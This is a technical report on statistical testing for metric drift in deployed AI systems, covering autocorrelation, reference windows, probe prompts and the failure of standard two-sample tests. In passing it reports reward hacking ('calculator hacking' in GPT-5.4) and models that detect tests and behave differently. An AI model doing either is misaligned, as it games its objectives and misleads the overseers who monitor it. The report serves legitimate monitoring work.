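# Testing whether the metrics of a deployed AI system have drifted from their pre-deployment reference

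## What is being compared, and the terms needed to compare it

Organisations that run an AI system usually keep measuring it after release. Every hour or day they compute a number, such as the share of wrong answers or the rate at which outputs broke a usage policy. These numbers, in time order, form a metric series. The operator normally also has measurements of the same metric from before release, for instance from a trial run, and has judged the behaviour they record acceptable. That part of the series is the reference window, and the part after release that the operator wants to check is the monitoring window. The task is to decide whether the same process generated both windows.

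Every metric fluctuates, so the averages of the two windows will differ a little even without drift. Drift is a lasting change in the process that generates the series. Most of the familiar tests for telling drift from fluctuation assume that each value is independent of the one before, which is rarely true of metric series. An unusual group of users or an overloaded server affects a metric for more than an hour, so one bad hour tends to follow another.

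*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a discussion paper without experiments, describes each interaction with a language model as a prompt, a response and any feedback from the user or a tool. A scoring function turns each interaction into a number, producing a sequence of scores. The interactions depend on one another because users react to earlier answers. The simplest theory of change detection assumes that the scores follow one distribution before some unknown moment and another afterwards. Xie suggests that for language models, a change in the distribution of a score *given the scores before it* may be more relevant. In the rest of this report, "the same process" therefore means the same rule for getting from past values to the next one, which is a stricter requirement than the same histogram.

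### Autocorrelation and the AR(1) model

Autocorrelation is the correlation between values of the same series at different times. At a distance (or lag) of k steps it is the covariance of x_t and x_(t-k) divided by the variance of the series:

ρ(k) = Cov(x_t, x_(t-k)) / Var(x_t)

A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time. Its values may still depend strongly on one another, as long as they do so in the same way throughout.

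The simplest useful model of such dependence is the autoregressive model of order one, or AR(1). In words, this hour's value is a constant, plus a fixed fraction of last hour's value, plus fresh noise. In symbols:

x_t = c + φ x_(t-1) + e_t

The noise e_t is called the innovation and is the part of the value that the past does not predict. Innovations have mean zero and constant variance σ², and they are uncorrelated with one another. An AR(p) model uses the last p values instead of one. The AR(1) series is stationary when φ lies between -1 and 1, and MathWorld gives its mean as c/(1-φ) and its autocorrelation at lag k as φ^|k|. If μ is the mean at every time, averaging both sides of the equation gives μ = c + φμ, so μ = c/(1-φ). Taking the variance of both sides in the same way gives Var(x_t) = σ²/(1-φ²). Both formulas divide by zero at φ = 1, where the series becomes a random walk and does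 not tend to return to any level.

### A running example

Suppose an automated grader checks a sample of a system's outputs every hour and gives that hour a violation score between 0 and 100. The score follows an AR(1) model with c = 2, φ = 0.6 and normally distributed innovations with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 2/0.4 = 5, and its standard deviation is 1/√(1-0.36) = 1.25. The operator has 300 reference values, covering 12.5 days, and 60 deployment values, covering 2.5 days. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

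Such a series can stay above or below its mean for hours without any drift. Suppose the score is at its mean of 5 and three innovations of +1 arrive in a row. The score rises to 6, then 6.6, then 6.96, because each hour carries over 60 per cent of the previous hour's excess. If the next three innovations are zero, it falls to 6.18, 5.71 and 5.42. An engineer would see a clear rise and peak over six hours on the dashboard and would probably start looking for a cause, although the only cause is three ordinary innovations that happened to be positive. On average this series stays on one side of its mean for 3.4 hours at a time, compared with 2 for independent values, so in 60 hours it crosses the mean about 17 times instead of about 30. Sixty such hours also give a less precise estimate of the mean than sixty independent ones would, which is known as having a smaller effective sample size.

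A test can go wrong on this series in two ways. It can signal drift when there is none, and the probability of that, over a stated period, is its false-alarm rate:

α = P(signal | no drift)

Or it can stay silent when the process has changed. The power of a test is the probability that it does signal, and it only means something for a drift of a given size δ:

power(δ) = P(signal | drift of size δ)

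A false-alarm rate applies to a stated period, which is easy to forget. An operator who tests every successive block of 60 hours at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent runs 146 tests a year and should expect about seven false alarms. Power can also need a time limit. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) monitors metrics turn by turn in conversations with language models. It sets its alarm threshold on streams without any change, so that alarms occur in less than a chosen share of them. It then counts an alarm as a detection only if it comes within 33 turns of the change.

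### What can drift

An AR(1) process with normal innovations has three parameters, and any of them can change: the constant c (and with it the mean), the persistence φ, and the innovation variance σ². The effects of these changes overlap.

| Process | Mean | Standard deviation of the score | Autocorrelation at lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: c = 2, φ = 0.6, σ = 1 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| c rises to 2.4 | 6 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
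| φ rises to 0.8, c unchanged | 10 | 1.67 | 0.8 |
| φ rises to 0.8, c falls to 1 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.8 |
| σ rises to 1.33 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.6 |

Because the mean is c/(1-φ), a rise in persistence alone doubles it. The two processes at the bottom of the table are harder to tell apart. They have the same mean and standard deviation and, because the scores are normally distributed, the same histogram. They differ only in the order of their values. With φ = 0.8, a bad spell takes about three hours to lose half its size, up from less than an hour and a half. With the larger σ, bad spells fade as fast as before, but the hourly surprises are bigger. A comparison of averages is not designed to detect either change, and a comparison of histograms could detect both but not distinguish them. The likelihood-ratio test can examine all three parameters together by comparing how well the model fits the data with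 and without the restriction that nothing changed.

Drift here means drift in the metric, but much of the machine-learning literature uses the word for something else. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, defines data drift as a shift of the inputs away from the training data, and concept drift as a change in the relation between inputs and predictions. It treats a gradual fall in the model's performance separately, as performance decay. Operators often watch the inputs because the correct answers needed to measure performance are not available while the system runs. Input drift is an unreliable substitute for measuring performance. A chatbot may start to receive many more questions in Spanish and answer them just as well, so that the inputs drift but the error rate does not. The error rate can also change while the questions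 stay the same, for example when the vendor updates the model. Xie lists the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, the feedback loop with users and the refusal policy among the places where a language-model system can change. A metric series shows only the combined effect of such changes.

A metric can also drift because the measuring instrument changes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined human votes on pairs of answers from frozen (unchanged) models. For seventeen of eighteen models, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose significantly, on average by 1.40 percentage points a month. When the paper subtracted the monthly change in pairs that did not include the model being examined, the average trend shrank to 0.19 points. A test that detected drift in this metric would have been correct, but little of the drift came from the models. Automated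 graders have the same problem, since a new version of the grading model can change the scores without notice (*Who Drifted*, 2026).

### Why drift and non-stationarity are different things

Drift and loss of stationarity can occur separately when the data depend on one another. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, 2019) came close to equating them. It defined drift as a distribution that differs between points in time, and noted that a stationary process has none. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) later gave counterexamples in both directions, showing that a stationary process can have drift and a non-stationary process can have none.

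In one of them, a series takes only the values -1 and +1. A fair coin decides its starting value, and it switches sign exactly once, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere in the observation period. Across all possible histories, half are at +1 and half at -1 at any given moment, so the distribution never changes. The correlation between two moments depends only on the gap between them (it is 1 - 2d for a gap of d, with the whole period as the unit), so the process also meets the fuller definition of stationarity given above. Yet anyone who watches a single history sees an abrupt and permanent jump. If -1 and +1 stood for two levels of a refusal rate, the operator would want an alarm.

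The opposite case is a sine wave that starts at an unknown point in its cycle, with some starting points ruled out. Its average over all possible histories varies with time, so the process is not stationary. But two observations are enough, with probability 1, to work out the starting point and predict the rest of the curve exactly.

Stationarity describes all the histories a process could have produced, but an operator has only one. Hinder and colleagues prove that the two notions coincide when there are many independent copies of a series. Someone with thousands of identical and independent deployments could look at each of them at one random moment and treat the results as independent data. For a single dependent series, they propose to understand drift as *unexpected* change, meaning change that a model cannot cope with unless someone retrains it. Their simulations fit this reading. A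 standard change-point detector located the jump to within two observations whether or not the process was stationary, and two common tests for stationarity gave the same results in both cases. However, the data were artificial, and Hinder and colleagues say it remains unclear how much the discrepancy between the two notions matters.

At least one real series varies periodically, as the sine wave does. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, put the same physics problem to a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, and collected 6,930 answers. They found no significant trend over the three months, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in the averaged scores and moved them by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that pattern is stable, the series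 is not stationary, because the expected score depends on the hour and the weekday, yet the system has not changed permanently. The study covers one task and one model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. Still, an operator who compares weekend scores with a weekday reference could mistake such a rhythm for drift.

### What practitioners say about detecting drift

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public record of how practitioners see the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report draws on three workshops in April and May 2025, with over 250 participants, and on 87 papers.

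Rao and colleagues place the question of whether a system still works as intended under "functionality monitoring", where they list detecting degradation and drift as a barrier. "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" one participant asked. Another wondered what happens to drift monitoring when operators respond quickly to what they see. This is a fair worry, because every intervention changes the process under test. Two other barriers are that good reference answers are often missing and that tracking a metric over a long period is expensive. Elsewhere in the report, a participant complains that people ignore the uncertainty of monitoring results. The quotations come from notes, and Rao and colleagues do not count how many participants shared each concern, so the report is better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are.

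The NIST report describes validated methods as still "nascent", and a count from the research literature supports this. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) identifies 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate the monitoring in live production. The NIST report adds that useful methods may already exist in other fields under other names. Such methods do exist for drift in a metric series, which statisticians and industrial engineers have studied for decades, though on other kinds of data.

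Some participants were still asking whether anyone had established performance baselines. They also wanted "deviation thresholds" for how far a metric may move from its baseline before somebody has to act.

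## Building the metric series and its reference

A baseline requires a series of metric values, which the operator has to build from logs. Suppose a system answers thousands of requests an hour. The operator draws m outputs at random from each hour, has a grader mark each one as a violation or not, and records the share of violations as that hour's value in the series.

### From logged outputs to a series

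Even if the system never changes, the share varies, because every hour's sample contains different outputs. If each output has the same probability p of being a violation, independently of the others, the share has the binomial variance

Var(share) = p(1 - p) / m

With p at 5 per cent and 200 graded outputs an hour, the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, so an hourly rate of 8 per cent is not remarkable. Halving this noise takes four times as many graded outputs. The formula understates the noise if several outputs come from the same conversation, since they tend to fail together. Sampling at most one output per conversation largely avoids this.

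Comparing the variance of a finished series with the variance that sampling alone would produce is a useful check, and it casts some doubt on the daily and weekly rhythms that Tschisgale and Wulff found in GPT-4o's physics scores. Their single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of about 0.0068. The strengths they report for the rhythms, which they say explain 20 per cent of the variance, imply a total variance of about 0.0069. Sampling noise accounts for nearly all of that. They also tested almost 90 frequencies against a 5 per cent threshold each, so about four should have exceeded it by chance, and six did. The rhythms may still be real, but the evidence for them is weaker than the 20 per cent figure suggests.

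Sampling noise also lowers the measured autocorrelation. Suppose the score in the running example is the true percentage of violating outputs, with a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 1.25 and an autocorrelation of 0.6. If the operator estimates it from 304 outputs an hour, sampling noise doubles the variance, and the measured autocorrelation drops to 0.3 at lag 1 and 0.18 at lag 2. An AR(1) series with 0.3 at lag 1 would have only 0.09 at lag 2, so the measured series is no longer AR(1), and someone who fits that model will underestimate how long periods of high violation rates last. The operator can grade ten times as many outputs, which brings the lag-1 value back to 0.55, or use a model with more lags.

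A rate also cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, while an AR model with normal innovations can produce any number. The usual remedy is the logit transform, which stretches the scale near both ends:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 - p) )

The noise in a logit-transformed rate depends on the rate itself. For a rate p measured on m outputs, the variance of the logit is roughly 1/(m p(1 - p)), so with 200 outputs its standard deviation is 0.32 at a rate of 5 per cent and 0.24 at 10 per cent. An operator who mainly wants constant noise can use the arcsine of the square root of the rate, whose variance is about 1/(4m) whatever the rate. Neither transform is needed if the rate stays well away from 0 and 1 and moves little.

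If m, the number of outputs graded per hour, varies, so does the variance of the metric, under any of these transforms. For example, if the operator grades 400 outputs in a busy hour and 50 in a quiet one, a constant 5 per cent rate has a standard deviation of 1.1 points in the busy hour and 3.1 points in the quiet one. A test that assumes constant variance will then raise most of its false alarms in quiet hours. Grading the same number every hour solves this, but quiet hours then count as much as busy ones in the overall average, so an operator who wants the average over outputs has to weight the hours by traffic.

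Rare events are harder to track as an hourly rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.4. One of them, "calculator hacking" (a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in what its training rewards), occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns. At that rate, 93 per cent of hours with 200 graded outputs would contain no cases. The logit of zero is undefined, so the operator has to smooth the rate first. For their own comparisons of rates, Williams and colleagues add half an event to the count and one to the number of trials. With this smoothing, going from no violations to one in 200 outputs moves the logit by 1.1, but going from ten to eleven moves it by only 0.1, so a single event looks like a jump. Longer intervals are a better solution, though the operator needs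 about 28,000 graded outputs, or nearly six days at 200 an hour, to expect ten cases per value. The operator can also model the counts directly.

### Why neighbouring values are correlated

Some autocorrelation comes from the way people compute the series. Dashboards often show a rolling average over the last W values. Let the original values be independent with variance σ². Each rolling average then has variance σ²/W. Two averages that are k steps apart share W - k values, and each shared value enters both with weight 1/W, so their covariance is (W - k)σ²/W². Dividing by the variance gives

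ρ(k) = 1 - k/W for k < W, and 0 from k = W onwards

A 24-hour rolling average of independent hourly values has an autocorrelation of 0.96 at one hour and 0.5 at twelve hours. The operator should test the hourly values and use the rolling average only for display.

Even a carefully computed series can vary for other reasons. One is that traffic changes with the time of day. If programmers use a tutoring system in the morning and pupils use it in the afternoon, and the two groups get different error rates, the overall error rate will rise and fall every day. Server load might matter too. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times, for instance by sending requests to compressed models, though they have no evidence that this caused the rhythms they found. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic flatly denies that it lowers the quality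 of its Claude models because of demand, time of day or server load.

Users can also send related requests without knowing one another. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sensors that recognise what people are doing. If one person is eating, it is probably lunchtime, which makes it more likely that a stranger is eating too. Similarly, thousands of people may ask a chatbot about the same news event within a few hours, and if the model handles that topic badly, its metrics will be poor throughout those hours. A system with memory produces autocorrelation even when the requests are unrelated. If a customer-service assistant keeps notes on a product and records a wrong price, every answer that uses the note is wrong until someone corrects it.

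The last cause is slow infrastructure faults, and Anthropic's postmortem describes one. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent of requests. Once a request had reached a wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. Anthropic began to deploy a fix on 4 September. The reference should include faults that last an afternoon and recur every few weeks, because they are part of the system's ordinary fluctuation, but a fault that lasts a month is drift for most purposes. The operator has to decide how long a disturbance may last before it counts as drift, because statistical tests cannot settle this.

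### Checking for autocorrelation

The autocorrelation function is simply the list of autocorrelations at lags 1, 2, 3 and so on. From n values with average x̄, the estimate at lag k is

r_k = Σ (x_t - x̄)(x_(t-k) - x̄) / Σ (x_t - x̄)²

where the upper sum runs from t = k+1 to n and the lower one from 1 to n. For independent data, about 95 per cent of these estimates fall within ±1.96/√n, which is ±0.11 for the 300 reference values of the running example and ±0.25 for the 60 deployment values. The shape of the plot is informative as well. An AR(1) series with a positive φ declines steadily towards zero. A daily cycle in hourly data produces a trough at lag 12 and a peak at lag 24, so the plot should extend beyond 24 hours.

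With 20 lags, one estimate will on average fall outside the band by chance. The Ljung-Box test avoids this problem by combining the first h lags into one number:

Q = n(n + 2) Σ r_k² / (n - k), summed over k = 1 to h

If the data are independent, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom. For the residuals of a fitted AR(p) model, it has h - p degrees of freedom instead. With ten lags, the 5 per cent threshold is 18.3. If the estimates in the running example equalled the true autocorrelations of 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and so on, Q would be about 171 for the reference window and 36 for the monitoring window, so the test would reject independence in both.

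Weak autocorrelation is easy to miss in short windows. In 300 values, an autocorrelation of 0.1 at lag 1 and none at longer lags adds only about 3 to a test statistic that averages 10 under independence. A non-significant result therefore does not justify using a test that requires independent data.

A significant result does not prove that the process has memory either. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (Read, 2018) argues that drift at an unknown time appears as dependence over time in a model's errors. Independent values whose mean jumps by one standard deviation halfway through a window have estimated autocorrelations of about 0.2 at short lags. If the reference window contains such a jump, the Ljung-Box test may well give a significant result, and the operator may model the change as ordinary persistence. It helps to plot the reference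 and compare its halves before fitting a model to it.

### Benchmark streams without autocorrelation

Machine learning researchers often evaluate drift detectors on synthetic data streams because they know exactly when the drift occurs. In *CaDrift*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) applied the Ljung-Box test with 20 lags to streams from three popular generators and to two real datasets.

| Stream | Origin | Inputs with significant autocorrelation | Label |
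|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | synthetic | 0 of 3 | not significant |
| Sine | synthetic | 0 of 2 | not significant |
| RandomRBF | synthetic | 2 of 4 | not significant |
| Electricity | real | 8 of 8 | significant |
| NOAA (weather) | real | 8 of 8 | significant |

Barboza and colleagues built a generator, CaDrift, to fill this gap. It produces data from a network of cause-and-effect relations and adds noise that follows an AR(1) process. Even with a noise autocorrelation of 0.1, the test rejected independence for all five inputs and the label.

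A fixed classifier makes independent errors on a stream of independent examples, at least until drift begins. A detector that rarely raises false alarms on SEA or Sine has therefore been tested only on the easy case, and its false-alarm rate on an autocorrelated metric is unknown. Souza and colleagues had already observed that most of the literature assumes independence, although several studies had found strong dependence in real data. The CaDrift experiments are indirect evidence because Barboza and colleagues tested inputs and labels rather than error rates, did not measure how any detector's false alarms change, and used no data from a language model. An operator who wants to adopt a published detector can run it on simulated series that have no drift and the same autocorrelation as their own reference, and count the alarms.

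### When a reference is valid

A reference is valid if the monitoring window would look like it without drift. One requirement is that both have the same mix of requests. Suppose a system breaks policy in 1 per cent of its answers about programming and 9 per cent of its answers about medicine. With equal numbers of both, its violation rate is 5 per cent. If medical questions grow to 70 per cent of traffic, the rate rises to 6.6 per cent, although the rate for each topic hasn't changed. The operator can keep a separate series for each type of request or weight the reference and monitoring windows to the same mix.

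The same version of the grader must score both windows, and the sampling interval must match. If an hourly AR(1) series with φ = 0.6 is sampled every three hours, the autocorrelation between successive readings is 0.6³, or about 0.22. Comparing an hourly reference with three-hourly monitoring data would therefore make persistence appear to fall sharply even if the process had not changed.

The reference also has to cover the cycles. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend collecting data at even intervals, ideally every hour, over a full week or a multiple of it. This is sensible even if the rhythms in their own data turn out to be weak. If the 300 reference hours of the running example begin at midnight on a Monday, 20 per cent of them fall on weekends, compared with 80 per cent of a 60-hour monitoring window that starts at noon on a Friday. This mismatch does no harm in the invented series, which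 has no weekly rhythm, but with real traffic 336 hours, or two full weeks, would be better. Even that reference would contain each hour of the week only twice, so it would give only a rough picture of a weekly pattern.

### Staging runs and the first weeks after launch

The obvious source of a pre-deployment reference is a staging run, in which the operator tests the system before release. Williams and colleagues give three reasons why the results can differ from real behaviour. The prompts may cover too few uses, developers often choose them for their difficulty, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

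An alternative is to replay real traffic. One study took recent conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The same graders scored these replies and the new model's real replies after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

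This is useful for deciding whether to release a model, but the predicted levels are too imprecise to serve directly as a reference for drift, because they were generally only within a factor of two to five of the real rates. If the true rate is twice the reference rate from the first day, a test with enough data will indicate drift even though nothing has changed since release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, where the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay and the production environment, such as tools that behaved differently, and not from changes in what users asked, so a staging run needs realistic tools as much as realistic prompts. With a perfect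 copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The reference can also come from the first weeks after launch. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* advises operators to collect initial production data over a representative period, including busy, quiet and seasonal phases. This reference reflects the real users, tools and servers. But it can only reveal changes since launch, so it cannot show whether the system behaves as it did when the operator approved it, and any fault present from the start is treated as normal behaviour.

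Anthropic's routing error shows how easily this could happen. An operator who launched a product on Sonnet 4 on 5 August might have used the first three weeks as the reference. If misrouting doubled a request's failure rate from 5 to 10 per cent and affected 0.8 per cent of requests, the average failure rate would rise by 0.04 points, too little to notice or to distort the reference much. If it had affected 16 per cent of requests from the first day, the reference would be 0.8 points too high, and every later window with the same fault would match it. Clean test results at launch would not have ruled the fault out, since Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

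Using both the staging run and the launch data is safer. The operator can first compare the level after launch with the staging run, allowing a generous margin, to check that it is plausible. If it is, and reviewers find nothing wrong in a sample of the early outputs, the operator can estimate the cycles and the autocorrelation from the launch data, since staging reproduces them poorly. The operator should then freeze this reference, because one that moves forward every week will gradually absorb a slow drift.

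### Live traffic and probe prompts

An operator can send the system the same set of test prompts repeatedly instead of grading live traffic, so that the mix of requests cannot change. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 100 pass-or-fail tests and 16 models. It sent identical bytes at 2 a.m. Eastern time, daily for most models, and checked the answers by exact string matching, so the grader could not drift. A complete run costs about 50 dollars. The tests are kept private so that developers cannot train on them.

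Fixed prompts also reduce sampling noise. Suppose a system passes 70 per cent of 100 tests on average. If it has a 70 per cent chance of passing each test, the standard deviation of its score is 4.6 points. If it always passes 60, always fails 20 and passes each of the other 20 half the time, the standard deviation is 2.2 points. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, found a similar pattern in the number of brands that language models recommend, which varied less than random (Poisson) counts across repeated answers to one question, but more when answers to many questions were pooled. This is modest support, because Żatuchin's company sells a product based on the method and an earlier version of the paper contained results from synthetic data that had replaced the real files.

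Some noise remains, however. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 swapped ranks between days in August 2026, and they conclude from such fluctuations that models may both improve and degrade after deployment. But the two models averaged 73 and 72 per cent. With about 100 tests, sampling noise could move each daily score by up to four points, so the order could change often without any change in either model. An earlier trial run is more suggestive of a real change, because GPT-5.6 Sol's results appeared to worsen within days in late July and OpenAI reported changes to the model on 29 July.

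If the prompt set is too large to run in full every hour, the operator should draw the prompts in random order. If the list were sorted by topic or difficulty, the hourly score would rise and fall as the run moved through it, and the ordering would create autocorrelation. With random order, differences in difficulty become ordinary sampling noise.

Probes miss uses that their prompts do not cover, including new ones that emerge after release, and a model may recognise probes as tests. They can also miss faults that affect only some requests. A run at 2 a.m. cannot detect a problem that occurs only in the afternoon. Under sticky routing like Anthropic's, probes sent in one session could all reach a healthy server while other users were getting bad answers. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. For a safety metric, live traffic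 should remain the main series because it records what users receive, with probes as a second series that changes in user behaviour cannot affect.

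## How autocorrelation misleads ordinary two-window tests

An operator with a reference window and a monitoring window usually runs a two-sample test on them. The test compares the difference between the windows with the differences that chance alone would produce. The standard versions assume independent values, so they greatly underestimate the size of chance differences when the autocorrelation is positive.

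### The tests in common use

The t-test compares averages. In Welch's version, which allows the two windows to have different variances, the statistic for the running example is

t = (x̄_M - x̄_R) / √(s_R²/300 + s_M²/60)

where R and M stand for the reference and monitoring windows and s² is the sample variance. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. With a standard deviation of 1.25 in both windows it is 0.18, so at the 5 per cent level the test signals drift when the averages differ by more than about 0.35.

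The Mann-Whitney test uses ranks, so a few extreme hours cannot dominate the result. It pairs every monitoring value with every reference value and counts the pairs in which the monitoring value is larger. Without drift, the count should be near 9,000 of the 18,000 pairs here, with a standard deviation of 736 if the values are independent. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distributions. For every level, it computes the share of values at or below that level in each window, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. For these window sizes, the 5 per cent threshold is a gap of about 0.19.

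Divergence measures compare histograms. A popular one in industry is the Population Stability Index (PSI). If p_j and q_j are the shares of category j in the two windows, then

PSI = Σ (p_j - q_j) ln(p_j / q_j)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is related to the PSI, but it cannot exceed ln 2 and remains defined when a category is empty in one window.

### Where monitoring tools assume independence

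*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes Amazon's monitoring service after more than two years of use. The service checked for drift with variants of the t-test and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For the t-test, it needed only the mean, standard deviation and number of observations in each window. Shuffling the values within a window changes none of these, so the t-test cannot account for autocorrelation.

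*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent proposal for AI agents, which plan and use tools on their own. It compares an agent's sequences of events with a baseline using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the agent's response times and resource consumption using the Mann-Whitney test. Response times are autocorrelated, because a backlog slows every request until it clears. The thresholds adapt to "historical variance". If that means the variance of the test results over many past windows, it might reduce the problem somewhat, but the description is too general to tell. The evaluation, which used 1,033 synthetic scenarios, does not settle the matter either. Its reported false positive rate of 0.0121 per cent is the share of the whole framework's detections that were wrong, and the drift test's own false-alarm rate could be very different.

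Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, state this assumption most explicitly. They list about eleven suitable tests, including all those above except the divergences, and say that all of them assume independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data. They allow the distribution to change between the two periods but require independence within each, and they leave dependence over time to future work. Assuming independence is more defensible for their data than for an hourly metric, because their observations are individual cases and two patients often have little to do with each other. Still, they reject a rival approach, conformal prediction, partly because correlations over time are "pervasive" in healthcare, an objection that also applies to the tests they recommend.

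*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026), the newest of these proposals, gives the PSI a significance test. Practitioners usually treat a PSI below 0.10 as little change and one above 0.25 as a reason to act, whatever the sample size. Ba instead multiplies the PSI by nm/(n+m), where n and m are the numbers of observations in the two windows, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. In one of the paper's simulated examples, a banking chatbot sorts 5,000 prompts a week into five categories, and the share of balance inquiries rises from 25 to 33 per cent. The PSI is 0.036, below the usual 0.10 cutoff, but the scaled value is 90.5, far above the 5 per cent threshold of 9.5.

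The scaled value depends heavily on the prompts being independent, which Ba concedes is only approximately true in production. Suppose prompts from the same day resemble each other slightly more than prompts from different days, perhaps because many customers check their balance on payday. With about 714 prompts a day, a correlation of 0.012 between any two prompts from the same day multiplies the variance of the weekly shares by 1 + 713 × 0.012, or about 9.5. Dividing 90.5 by 9.5 gives a value right at the threshold. A correlation that small would be very hard to notice in the individual prompts.

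### The variance of an average

The size of the error follows from the variance of an average. Let V be the variance of a single value. The variance of an average of n values is the sum of the covariances of all pairs, including each value with itself, divided by n²:

Var(x̄) = (1/n²) Σ Σ Cov(x_s, x_t)

The n pairs with s = t contribute V each. For each lag k there are 2(n - k) ordered pairs that lie k steps apart, and each contributes Vρ(k). Collecting terms gives

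Var(x̄) = (V/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 - k/n) ρ(k)], summed over k = 1 to n - 1

With independent values the bracket equals 1, and the familiar V/n remains. Nguyen, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart*, use this formula for AR(1) data in industrial quality control, with φ^k in place of ρ(k). In a long window, the factor 1 - k/n is close to 1 at all lags where φ^k still matters. The sum φ + φ² + φ³ + ... equals φ/(1-φ), so the bracket approaches

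1 + 2φ/(1-φ) = (1+φ)/(1-φ)

V times this factor is the long-run variance. Dividing n by the same factor gives the effective sample size, n(1-φ)/(1+φ).

In the running example, φ = 0.6, so the factor is 1.6/0.4 = 4 (the exact formula for n = 60 gives 3.9). The average of the 60 deployment values is therefore only as precise as an average of 15 independent values, and the average of the 300 reference values only as precise as one of 75. The true standard error of the difference between the averages is √4 = 2 times the one used in the t-test, or 0.35 instead of 0.18. The test signals when the difference exceeds 1.96 of its own standard errors, which is 0.98 true standard errors. A normal variable exceeds that threshold in either direction with a probability of about 33 per cent. An operator who tests every successive block of 60 hours would get about 48 false alarms a year instead of seven.

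| φ | Variance factor | 60 values are worth | False-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.6 | 0.25 | 240 | 0.01% |
| -0.3 | 0.54 | 111 | 0.8% |
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 32 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 15 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6.7 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 3.2 | 65% |

Negative autocorrelation has the opposite effect. A high value tends to precede a low one, so their errors partly cancel and the average is more precise than V/n implies. This can happen when an operator works through a fixed list of prompts without repeats, because an hour that uses up many of the hard prompts leaves easier ones for the next hour. The t-test then gives almost no false alarms, but it also misses real drift. At φ = -0.6, its threshold is twice as high as it needs to be.

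Longer windows do not lower the false-alarm rate. The factor stays at 4 however many values there are, so the t-test still raises a false alarm 33 per cent of the time with 6,000 values in each window. More frequent measurement raises the rate. If the operator recorded the score every 20 minutes, the autocorrelation between neighbours would be the cube root of 0.6, or 0.84, assuming that the process and not sampling noise causes the fluctuations. The 180 values from 60 hours would still be equivalent to only about 15 independent ones, but the t-test would treat them as 180 independent values and raise a false alarm 57 per cent of the time.

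Switching to a test that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution does not help either. For a normal AR(1) series, the autocorrelation of the ranks at lag k is (6/π) arcsin(φ^k/2), only slightly below φ^k. At φ = 0.6 this gives a variance factor of 3.9 and a false-alarm rate of 32 per cent for the Mann-Whitney test. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is harder to correct because its variance factor depends on the value at which the two distributions are compared. The factor is about 3 at the median and smaller towards the extremes, so no single correction factor works for the whole test.

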